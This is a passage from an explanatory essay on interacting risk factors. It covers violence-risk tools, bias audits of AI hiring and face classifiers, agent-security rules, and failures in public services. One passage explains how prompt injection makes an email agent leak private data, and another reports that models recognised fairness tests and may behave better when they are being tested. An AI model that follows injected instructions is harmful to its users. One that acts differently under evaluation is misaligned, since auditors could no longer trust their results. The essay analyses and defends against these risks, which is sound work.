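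This is a good reason to use a list, but it doesn't show whether an assessor who has completed the list should add up the ratings or consider them as a whole. *The Association between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* (Chevalier, 2017) compared total scores with assessors' final ratings from the same tools, across 69 samples with 10,871 people. The AUC was 0.701 for the final rating and 0.698 for the total, and the difference was statistically significant in only eight samples.

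On average, assessors gained almost nothing by replacing the total with their own judgment. But when Chevalier put the total and the final rating into the same statistical model, the rating added information. Among people with the same total, those with a higher final rating had roughly twice the odds of the predicted outcome (odds ratio 1.96). If a total goes with a 20% risk, for example, doubling the odds raises the risk to about 33%.

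These two findings can both be true if the total and the final rating are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Two witnesses who are each right 70% of the time are more useful together than either is alone, unless they always make the same mistakes. An organisation would therefore do best to record both the total and the final rating, and use past cases to decide how much weight to give each.

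The extra information may come from interactions, if assessors noticed that two factors were especially dangerous together. But they may also have known something that was not on the list, or given a serious factor more weight than the fixed scores of 0, 1 or 2 allowed. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the products of pairs of factors to the model. If the assessors were responding to those combinations, the final rating's odds ratio should fall towards 1.

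Comparisons between whole tools don't settle the matter either, because they mix the effect of the final step with differences in the factors, the assessors and the people assessed. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment tools versus actuarial instruments* describes one set of results with no significant difference between actuarial and structured judgment tools. Ryland (2025) reviewed 29 studies of tools used by police and found that the actuarial ones did better, although the average AUC for all the tools was only 0.67. The review also found that studies led by a tool's developers reported notably better performance than independent ones.

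### What happens when professionals override a score

Many actuarial tools include a professional override, which lets an assessor change the risk level the score produced. Overrides are a more realistic test of the broken-leg exception, because assessors choose the cases in which they think the formula is wrong.

Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision*, studied 40,539 people assessed with a tool that adds up an offender's risks and needs. Assessors overrode the result in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

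*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found the same problem across 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it, so the assessors' changes removed almost half of the original score's advantage over guessing.

Part of that loss may come from assessors moving people up to the top level, which erases the differences between their ratings. Suppose 50 people are rated medium risk and 20% of them reoffend, while another 50 are rated high risk and 40% reoffend. The AUC is 0.62. If assessors move all 100 to "very high", the AUC falls to 0.5 because everyone has the same rating. That would be a serious failure if the aim was to rank people, but not necessarily if the aim was to make sure everyone in the group was closely supervised.

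To find out whether the overrides led to better decisions, researchers would need to know how often people reoffended after an assessor raised their risk level. If people moved from medium to high reoffend at the usual rate for the high level, the assessors were right, but if they reoffend at the medium rate, the assessors imposed extra restrictions for no reason. Supervision complicates this test because it may prevent some crimes and reveal others.

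The 16-to-1 ratio suggests that spotting interactions was not the main motive. If a formula ignores interactions but gets the average risk at each level right, any people it rates too low at that level must be balanced by others it rates too high. Assessors who spotted interactions would therefore find reasons to lower some ratings as well. Caution is a more likely explanation, since an official may face public blame for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but rarely for supervising someone who would have been harmless. Orton and colleagues also found that the use of overrides varied with gender, race and type of offence. The weaker predictions give little support to the view that this variation reflects real differences in risk.

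The tree program's developers recommend instead that a clinician review the program's estimate alongside other information without changing it. For example, if a patient with a low score makes a convincing threat against someone, the clinician may treat the patient more cautiously than the score alone would warrant. They admit that such a review could make predictions worse as well as better. But because the original estimate stays on record, someone can later check whether the estimate or the clinician's judgment was right.

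These results are a reason for an organisation that scores AI systems not to let officials change a risk level whenever they feel uneasy. But the overridden scores came from tools that researchers had tested against later offending, and nobody has tested most AI checklists against later harm. An official who overrides an untested total has less accuracy to lose. A rule that names its exceptions in advance, like the profiling rule in the EU's AI Act, also keeps officials from treating every case as an exception.

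### Why the gains are so small

Decision trees and expert judgment have both added less than their supporters hoped. The interactions between these risk factors may be small, or they may be large but the data too noisy to reveal them. Expert judgment may also have fallen short because assessors had useful information but used it badly.

Noise hides interactions between factors more than their separate effects. Suppose 50% of people with both of two factors become violent, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that half of the population has each factor, independently of the other, and that assessors record each one correctly 80% of the time.

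| | True figures | Figures in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, neither factor | 10% | 11.6% |
| Violent, one factor | 10% | 16.4% |
| Violent, both factors | 50% | 35.6% |
| Average effect of one factor | 20 points | 12 points |
| Additive interaction | 40 points | 14.4 points |

The average effect of a factor shrinks to 60% of its true size, but the interaction shrinks to 36%, because an error in either factor blurs it. The number of people needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the square of how much it shrinks, so researchers would need nearly three times as many people as with perfect records to detect the average effect, and nearly eight times as many to detect the interaction. In the records, the risk also appears to rise with one factor alone, so adding the factors would look more reasonable than it is.

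The violence studies have plenty of this noise. Monahan and colleagues relied on patients' own accounts of their arrests, their fathers' drug use and their recent violence. They had only 176 violent patients and 106 factors, which form 5,565 possible pairs. With so many pairs and so few cases, a search will miss real combinations and find false ones. *Cannabis, a Significant Risk Factor for Violent Behavior (2018)* reports, for instance, that cannabis use disorder and impulsivity interact in people with early psychosis. The interaction is medically plausible, but the study had only 62 violent patients, so the result needs confirmation in a larger group.

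There may also be a limit on how well any method can predict violence. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* refers to a "glass ceiling" in the field that keeps AUCs from rising above the 0.70s. Whether someone becomes violent depends partly on what happens after the assessment, such as losing a job or getting into an argument, which no checklist, tree or expert can take into account. If this is the main limit, different methods will have similar AUCs even if some represent the known risks more accurately.

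The evidence for each explanation varies with the method. Overfitting clearly explains much of the trees' disappointing performance, since Bokhari and Hubert reproduced the drop in accuracy with the same patients. Poor use of discretion best explains the overrides, given how often they went in one direction and how much they reduced accuracy. The evidence that interactions are truly small is the weakest, because a search through a few hundred noisy cases could easily miss large ones. Chevalier's odds ratio also shows that the totals left out something assessors could see, whether or not it was an interaction.

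Studies of AI can avoid some of this noise because researchers can add a risk factor to an AI system, remove it, and run the same task again, which they can't do with a patient's violent fantasies.

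## What controlled tests show about interacting harms in AI systems

To test whether two factors interact, a researcher needs four versions of the same case: one with neither factor, two with one factor each, and one with both. An AI system can judge all four. Much of the research that uses this method is about bias, because changing the name on a job application is easy and leaves everything else the same.

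### Face classifiers and darker-skinned women

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known early example, compared groups of real people instead of matched cases. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. It grouped the portraits by sex and by lighter or darker skin.

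If the effects of sex and skin type are additive, the error rate for darker-skinned women should equal the rate for lighter-skinned men plus the gap for sex and the gap for skin type. For IBM's program, that is 0.3% + 6.8% + 11.7% = 18.8%.

| Program | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women, if the gaps add | Darker women, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.7% | 20.8% |
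| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 34.7% |

The observed rates are 13 to 29 percentage points above the sums, so all three programs show a large additive interaction. The multiplicative scale is less useful here because multiplying IBM's ratios would predict an impossible error rate of 284%, and the calculation depends on a baseline of about one error among 385 lighter-skinned men.

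Most of the darker-skinned people were African politicians and most of the lighter-skinned ones were Nordic, so differences in photo quality between countries could have caused some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the 437 South Africans separately. In this group, Microsoft's program made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the program's true error rate for them may not be zero.

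A classifier's cut-off could produce this pattern. The classifier calculates a score for each face and labels the face male or female depending on which side of the cut-off the score falls. If each of two factors moves the score halfway to the cut-off, neither causes many errors alone, but together they push many faces across it. The factors then interact in their effect on errors, even though their effects on the score simply add.

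Skin colour itself may not be one of the two factors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) noted that most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair, and tested whether hair affected the result. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes experiments in which skin type by itself had a minimal effect. A developer who corrected only for skin colour might therefore leave most of the errors in place.

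As in the example of the invented benefits agency, a point-sum score can represent this interaction with a conversion table. If being a woman and having darker skin each add one point, the table for IBM would convert totals of 0, 1 and 2 into error rates of 0.3%, about 10% and 34.7%.

### Passing each check and failing the combination

An auditor who checks one attribute at a time can miss a problem altogether. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for jobs, and an AI system shortlists the following number of people from each.

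| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 70 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The system shortlists half of the Black applicants, half of the white applicants, half of the women and half of the men, so it passes separate checks for race and gender. But Black women and white men are less than half as likely to be shortlisted as Black men and white women.

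Kearns, Neel and colleagues studied this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), their remedy uses one algorithm to search for the subgroup that the system treats most unfairly and another to adjust the system in response. The search can be extremely hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods can often do it. The 2026 work also cites later tests in which common methods for making AI fairer satisfied the check on each attribute but still left large gaps between subgroups.

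No weights can make an additive checklist represent the shortlisting example, for the same reason that none could separate the benefits agency's two harmful pairs of factors from its safe ones. The checklist would need a question about the combination of factors.

But a system can also pass each check and fail on a combination when there is no interaction. American regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination (the four-fifths rule). If women are selected at 85% of the men's rate, and Black applicants at 85% of the white applicants' rate, both comparisons pass. If the two disadvantages multiply, Black women are selected at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the white men's rate, which fails.

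In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 10,000 real candidate-job pairings. DeepSeek R1's lowest ratio was 0.850 for sex and 0.809 for race, so it passed on both, but its lowest ratio for race and sex together was 0.620. Multiplying the separate ratios gives 0.69, which is within the 0.084 margin of error around the observed figure. For all ten models compared, the product was within 0.07 of the combined ratio.

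An auditor who multiplied the two ratios would therefore have predicted most of these failures without testing the combinations. Adding the ratios' logarithms would give the same predictions. The ratios may partly reflect real differences between candidates, because the résumés were genuine and the models were not given anyone's race or sex. Anzenberg and colleagues also work for Eightfold, a hiring-software company whose model had the best results.

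### Audits that change only the name

Researchers can use invented résumés to rule out differences in candidates' qualifications as the cause of differences in scores. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) created about 361,000 résumés with random work histories, education and skills. They gave each résumé a name that suggested the candidate's race and sex, then asked GPT-3.5 to score it from 0 to 100.

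| Candidate | Score compared with a white man |
|---|---|
| White woman | +0.223 |
| Black man | −0.303 |
| Black woman, if the effects add | −0.080 |
| Black woman, observed | +0.379 |

The combined effect has the opposite sign from the sum of the separate effects. A Black name lowered a man's score by 0.303 points but raised a woman's by 0.156. These effects average to a loss of 0.074 points, which matches the gap An and colleagues found between all Black and all white candidates. That gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level, so a check on race alone could easily have missed the penalty for Black men.

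Because this is a reversal, no fixed number of points for race would be right. How much it matters in practice depends on the cut-off score. If an employer accepted everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% would pass. Compared with white men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Adding the separate effects of race and gender would predict no difference between Black women and white men.

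The researchers later extended the study to five models. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five favoured women and most penalised Black men.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another audit, found no consistent pattern. It compared ratings of résumés for six race-and-sex groups with ratings of résumés that had no name, and the effects varied with the model, the résumé and the group. In one human-resources test, a version of Google's Gemini penalised only Black men. The audit reports this result as exploratory because it did not meet the stricter threshold that researchers use when they run many tests.

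Newer models also behave differently from GPT-3.5. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back candidates in 24,024 pairs that were identical except for a Black or white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, while every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Even the direction of a single effect can depend on how researchers ask the question, since GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in these yes/no decisions but had favoured women when An and colleagues asked for scores.

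Gao and colleagues used all four combinations of race and sex but reported the race gap and the sex gap separately. Both gaps were close to zero for GPT-5.4-mini, which is reassuring about each attribute on its own. But the invented shortlist contains an interaction even though both of its gaps are exactly zero, so these results can't rule out an interaction.

The same limit applies to one of the most careful recent audits. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference. They did test one kind of interaction, whether the gap between groups changed when a model ranked candidates side by side instead of rating them one at a time, but none of those 12 tests found a clear effect.

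Models may also behave better when they can detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models several applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications varied in quality, which made the comparison less obvious, the models gave that answer 2% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on the version with varied applications.

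### When the setting changes the bias

A candidate's identity can also interact with the wording of a job advert. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote two versions of each of 20 adverts, one with equal-opportunity language and one with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version greatly lowered the scores that six small open models gave to non-white candidates. When the models played job-seekers, the second version selectively discouraged the non-white ones. An audit that used only the first version would have missed much of the bias. An additive checklist that assigned the wording a fixed number of points would overstate its harm to white applicants and understate its harm to the others.

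The order of candidates can affect a model's choice far more than their sex does. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, tested GPT-4o-mini on pairs of candidates. When the pair was a man and a woman, the model picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, and it picked the woman 54.8% of the time overall. If women and men were in the favoured position equally often, these figures imply roughly the following chances of being chosen.

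| | Favoured position | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 97.6% | 12.0% |
| Man | 88.0% | 2.4% |

Being a woman adds 9.6 percentage points to a candidate's chance of selection in either position, so there is no interaction on the additive scale. But it multiplies that chance by 1.1 in the favoured position and by 5 in the other. The additive result follows from the design, because any gain for one candidate in a pair is a loss for the other. A score that adds percentage points would represent these results exactly, while one that multiplies chances would need an interaction term.

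### Most combinations of identities are close to the sum

These studies each examined one or two combinations chosen in advance. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely. They wrote 10,000 short descriptions of invented people in India, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste. Thirteen open language models then rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression.

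Rahul and colleagues compared the models' ratings for 738 pairs of labels, such as "transgender" and "senior citizen", with the sum of the two labels' separate effects. On average, a model's ratings differed reliably from the sum for 22 pairs (3.0%).

Many audits instead report an interaction whenever a combination fares worse than each label alone. Rahul and colleagues show that this is a mistake, because effects that only add can produce the same result. If a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression, a Muslim woman who gets both increases is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the starting point, further than either label alone would put her.

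To measure false positives, the paper used artificial datasets built with no interactions. The common test reported an average of 66 interactions per dataset, all false, while the paper's own test reported 0.09. On the real answers, the common test flagged 52 pairs per model, and about nine of those were among the 22 pairs whose combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

Gender identity and sexual orientation produced the strongest interactions in every model. In one of these interactions, a typical model rated a queer transgender person's anxiety 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the sum of the two labels' separate effects. Adding the separate effects would therefore slightly overestimate the anxiety that models attribute to this group. The difference weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts.

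The search also missed at least one interaction, between caste and class. Some combinations of the two had fewer than 50 people, too few to test, so Rahul and colleagues made matched sets of four descriptions that differed only in those labels. Caste and class clearly interacted in 12 of the 13 models. The models rated a poor Dalit (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste system) as more conscientious and less outgoing than you would expect from adding the separate effects of the two labels.

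The 3.0% figure therefore includes only the interactions that this test could detect, and it also depends on the scale. It rose to 7.5% when the researchers analysed the individual questionnaire answers instead of nine summary scores. The figure also doesn't measure harm, since a rating that differs from the sum may help the person or have no consequences. Still, a sum would be a good first approximation for most of these pairs, and a designer could add separate questions for the few whose ratings clearly differ from it.

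### Three properties that are dangerous together

Rahul and colleagues tested labels in pairs, which would not reveal a harm that needs three factors. For example, Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining, in one agent, access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. A language model receives its user's requests and a stranger's email as the same kind of input, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. An email assistant has all three properties if it can see the user's inbox, reads messages from strangers, and can send replies.

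Removing any one of the properties blocks this kind of theft.

| Property removed | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent has nothing secret to reveal |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The attacker has no way to instruct the agent |
| A channel to the outside | The data can't reach the attacker |

If p, u and c are 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, the risk of theft is proportional to

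p × u × c

Because this is a three-way interaction, a tester who tried every pair of properties with the third switched off would find no thefts and might wrongly conclude that all three are safe together.

Willison argues from how information moves, not from an experiment. His argument gives good reason to think that all three properties are necessary, because an agent can't leak data without a way to send it out. It doesn't establish how often an agent with all three would leak data, which depends on how well the agent resists attacks and what other protections it has. Researchers could measure that by building the same agent with each of the eight combinations of these properties and giving every version the same tasks.

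Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the example of an email assistant. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, quotes the rule itself. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a single session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
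- it can change things or communicate externally

Meta's rule is a point-sum score, with one point for each property and a cut-off of 3. Adding the points works because the rule scores only these three properties. If they were among ten equally weighted questions, the total would not single out this combination. Neither would OWASP's AIVSS formula, but KYA would if someone had named the combination.

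The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as sending information. Samsen Knowledge's notes on the *Agents Rule of Two* say this extends the rule to risks such as altered files and unwanted purchases. But the broader property makes a simple count less reliable. Conffab describes a diagram that labels any two properties as "Safe". That label makes sense for data theft, but an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files might do damage without access to private data.

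Unequal weights would handle both dangers. If untrustworthy input and the ability to act are worth two points each, and access to private data is worth one, a cut-off of 4 catches both the damaging pair and the full trio. The other two pairs score 3 and fall below it. But many useful agents would also reach the cut-off, including ones whose actions are trivial.

If an agent needs all three properties, the rule requires a person to approve its actions. The protection this gives depends on what that person notices.

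### What a human reviewer adds

Many scores, including KYA's basic sum, treat human review as a fixed benefit. This would be right if a reviewer prevented the same amount of harm in every system. But reviewers can only correct mistakes that the system makes. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share c of its mistakes, the errors that remain are

e × (1 − c)

The table shows how many errors reviewers would prevent in 1,000 decisions, using invented rates.

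| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 10% of errors | 2 | 20 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 12 | 120 |

Raising the catch rate from 10% to 60% prevents 100 more errors when the system is often wrong, but only 10 more when it is usually right. A sum of logarithms can represent this additive interaction, as long as the catch rate stays the same from one system to another.

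The value of c may not stay the same. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them, and those with hundreds of cases to finish may approve whatever the system recommends. An explanation could help a reviewer spot a bad recommendation, or make that recommendation more persuasive. In each case c would depend on another item on the form, so separate points for human review, accuracy, explanations and workload would not be enough.

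One experiment gives reason to doubt that human reviewers catch an AI system's bias at a high rate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the AI was moderately biased, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

Suppose an AI system recommends 60% of white candidates and 50% of equally qualified Black candidates. If reviewers follow its recommendations in a random 90% of cases and treat everyone equally in the rest, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 9. If the system were more biased and the gap were 30 points, it would shrink to 27. In this simple model, review removes a tenth of the gap, so it removes more points when the system is more biased.

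The 90% figure is the highest that Wilson and colleagues observed. It doesn't mean people missed 90% of errors, because following a good recommendation is correct. Researchers also can't tell from it whether explanations or a lighter workload would have helped. To find out, they would have to vary those conditions along with the system's accuracy and count how many bad recommendations people caught in each combination.

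An agency could run a small version of this test on its own staff by slipping cases with known mistakes into the review queue, on busy days and quiet ones, and recording how many the officers catch before any decision takes effect. That count would be a better basis for scoring human review than checking whether an officer is present.

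## What published assessments and past failures can show

An experiment can show that two factors interact, but not how often that combination causes harm in real public services. To measure that, researchers would have to compare assessments made before a system's launch with what happened to people afterwards. Canada publishes the pre-launch assessments needed for this comparison.

Kaye counted 22 completed assessments in August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, where departments publish the forms, lists at least five more from the following year. They cover a border agency app, police transcription software, an administrative aid for immigration staff, inspections of employers who hire temporary foreign workers, and facial recognition for passports. The total is at least 27, more than six years after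 the assessments became mandatory.

The government's separate AI register, launched in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. Systems that play no part in decisions about clients don't need an assessment, so the gap between 27 and 409 does not measure non-compliance. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the systems on the register are for internal use, and that the entries contain little information about staff discretion, training or how staff handle uncertainty. A researcher could not use the register to find out which inaccurate systems also have weak human review.

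### How close the totals come to the cut-offs

Levels from different years are hard to compare because the form keeps changing, but three of the published assessments used version 0.10.0. They cover the employment insurance model described at the start, the assistant for clearing pay cases at Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), and the immigration department's tool for sorting work-permit applications (IRCC, 2023).

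A 2024 scoring table from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat appears to match this version. Its maximums are 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, so Level 2 began at 32 or 33 points, depending on rounding, and the 15% deduction required 37 mitigation points.

| System | Raw score | Share of 126 | Mitigation score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment insurance model | 30 | 24% | 29 | 1 |
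| Work-permit sorting | 52 | 41% | 35 | 2 |
| Pay assistant | 54, cut to 46 | 43%, cut to 37% | At least 37 | 2 |

The discount did not change the level of any of the three. The pay assistant would have been at Level 2 without it. The work-permit tool fell two mitigation points short of the discount, but would have stayed at Level 2 even with the reduced score of 44.

The employment insurance model was much closer to a cut-off. In an older assessment of a closely related model, the same official at Employment and Social Development Canada answered "yes" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, which added three points, but in the later assessment the answer was "no". The same three points would have raised the later total to 33, or 26%, and put the model at Level 2, where peer review is mandatory.

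One total just below a cut-off is no evidence that departments choose their answers to stay below it. If they did, totals would cluster just below the cut-offs and be scarce just above them. But if three totals fell close to a cut-off, all three would be below it by chance one time in eight. With only 27 assessments, spread over several versions of the form, we could detect only a very obvious pattern.

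### What one completed form contains

Of the employment insurance model's 30 points, 18 came from questions about data and nine from the impact area. In the older assessment, the estimated loss for claimants whom the model wrongly marked as "no change" was $300 at the median and $900 on average, so a few claimants must lose far more than most.

Neither version of the form includes a question about how many people a system affects. If the model wrongly closed 5,000 claims at an average loss of $900, claimants would lose $4.5 million in total. The department could still answer "little to no impact" on economic interests, which scores one point, because the typical loss is small.

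*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises another completed Canadian assessment for subjective yes/no questions that leave no room to elaborate. The employment insurance form does have text boxes for explaining the severity ratings. But Employment and Social Development Canada put the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in three of the six boxes, including the one for explaining why the effects on people's rights would be small. Only the box on economic effects mentions anything that could go wrong.

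Two of the answers also appear to contradict each other. The model gets risk points for connecting to other IT systems and a mitigation point for using its information in a closed system with no such connections, and both count toward its score. A peer reviewer might have noticed the contradiction, but the model was at Level 1, which didn't require peer review. Benoit Deshaies, who helps run the process at the secretariat, acknowledged to Kaye that assessments vary in quality. He and his colleague Dawn Hall thought assessments were better when lawyers and experts in the relevant service worked on them alongside IT staff.

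The form has no place to record what happened after launch, so none of these details show whether the model harmed anyone. The public record therefore can't show whether systems with higher totals do more harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now tells departments to review their assessments on a schedule and monitor results, so some departments may already have this data. Publishing an error rate with each update would be an easy first step.

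The closest thing to a follow-up is *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), which compared the immigration department's assessment of its system for sorting visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. For many applicants, waiting without knowing why was a harm in itself, and the assessment did not adequately capture it. This harm also depends on circumstances, since a three-month delay may only annoy a tourist but could make someone else miss a funeral. However, people who post on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants, and they usually can't tell whether software, an officer or a staff shortage delayed their application. The study gives good reason to think the form omits a kind of harm, but it can't be used to estimate how common that harm is.

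### Robodebt

Official inquiries have examined a few failures in much more depth than any of these assessments. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared annual incomes in tax records with the fortnightly incomes people had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply pay records, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

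Averaging goes wrong when earnings vary. Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then earns $2,000 in each of the other 13. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she earned $13,000 while on benefits. The calculation would be right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. The harm from averaging therefore depends on how irregular a person's work is, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work.

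The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described how other protections also failed. Officers used to check mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government added a 10% fee to many debts, hired debt collectors and took money out of tax refunds. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt, but the department carried on without appealing. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

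None of these conditions seems enough alone to have caused the harm. Averaging was no better as evidence when officers did it by hand, as they sometimes had before the scheme, but officers had handled only about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the automated scheme contacted as many as 20,000 people a week. Automation with accurate fortnightly pay data would mostly have found real overpayments. A weak appeals process does little damage when the original decisions are right.

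The number of uncorrected wrongful debts is roughly

people contacted × share with a false debt × share who can't disprove it × share whose appeal fails or who never appeal

where each share applies to the people left by the step before. Halving any one of these halves the total, so the conditions multiply each other. A sum of logarithms could represent that part. The formula doesn't cover what a debt does to someone who can't pay it. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts from the scheme.

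### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families over childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee called its 2020 report on the affair *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice). Parents who couldn't document their own share of the childcare costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit. Fraud teams treated parents as suspects for using the same childcare agency as other suspects. The authority refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, and the highest administrative court upheld full repayment until 2019.

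Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in Robodebt. A model selected applications for officers to check, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in that model.

The repayment rule hit poor families hardest because they received the largest benefits. In an invented example, childcare costs €10,000 a year and a parent can't prove they paid the last €200. The benefit covers 95% of costs for a poor family and 33% for a richer one.

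| | Repay only the unproven part | Repay everything |
|---|---|---|
| Poor family | €190 | €9,500 |
| Richer family | €66 | €3,300 |

Requiring full repayment multiplies both families' debts by 50, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. The interaction is large on the additive scale, because the rule costs the poor family €6,076 more than the richer one. The poor family also has less money to repay the debt, and a refused payment plan matters more to it.

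In the Dutch case, the requirement to repay benefits in full could ruin a family even without an algorithm or an accusation of fraud. The compensation scheme covers parents harmed by the harshness of the rules as well as those whom officials treated with bias. But the fraud teams and the model influenced which families came under scrutiny, and the courts let the repayment rule continue for years. The scandal probably needed several of these conditions to reach the scale it did.

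### What a questionnaire would have recorded

The next table sets the conditions in both cases against the questions in version 0.10.0 of Canada's form.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | What the form asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Software calculated debts | A model chose whom to check | Whether automation is full or partial |
| Burden of proof | People had to disprove a debt | Parents had to document their payments | Nothing |
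| Recovery | Fees, debt collectors, lost tax refunds | A full year's benefit, often without a payment plan | Only how severe the economic effects are |
| Appeal | The department carried on despite tribunal rulings | The highest court upheld the rule | Whether clients have a way to challenge decisions |
| People affected | Benefit claimants, many with irregular work | Many poor and immigrant families | Whether clients are particularly vulnerable |

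The form would have recorded automation and vulnerability, and given both countries credit for having an appeals process. It had no question about who had the burden of proof, which was central to both cases. An assessment of the Dutch model might also have missed the repayment rule, since the rule applied to every parent, not only those the model had picked out.

Nobody can say what either scheme would have scored, because the answers would have depended on what officials knew and were willing to write down. The Canadian form includes a question about whether a project needs new policy authority. In 2014, Australian government lawyers advised that averaging was unlawful under existing legislation, but the proposal that went to ministers stated that no change in the law was needed. Officials could have given the same wrong answer to the question on the form.

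A question about the combination, such as "Can the department demand money based on an estimate that the person has to disprove?", would have been harder to answer in a way that sounded harmless. That question is easy to write in hindsight, but it is less clear whether anyone would have thought of it in 2014.

Inquiries investigate disasters, so they can't show how common the same conditions are in systems that work. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 benefit systems fail badly, and an inquiry into those failures finds that eight of the 10 combined automated debts with weak appeals. If 200 of the 1,000 systems have this combination, 4% of them fail, compared with 0.25% of the rest. If 800 have it, 1% of each group fails and the combination makes no difference.

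An inquiry starts from the harm and looks for everything that went wrong, so it will nearly always find several causes. The best evidence about combinations of causes comes from comparisons within a case, such as between averaging by officers and averaging by software. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single change, because the Australian government changed several things at once.

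### Why data will rarely settle the matter

Larger datasets would help, and a short calculation shows how large they would have to be. Suppose researchers have N systems, split equally among four groups: neither factor, A only, B only, and both. Suppose also that the measure of harm has the same variance, σ², within each group.

The main effect of A is the average for the N/2 systems with A minus the average for the N/2 without it. Its variance is

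σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The interaction is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. It combines four averages, each from N/4 systems, so its variance is

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

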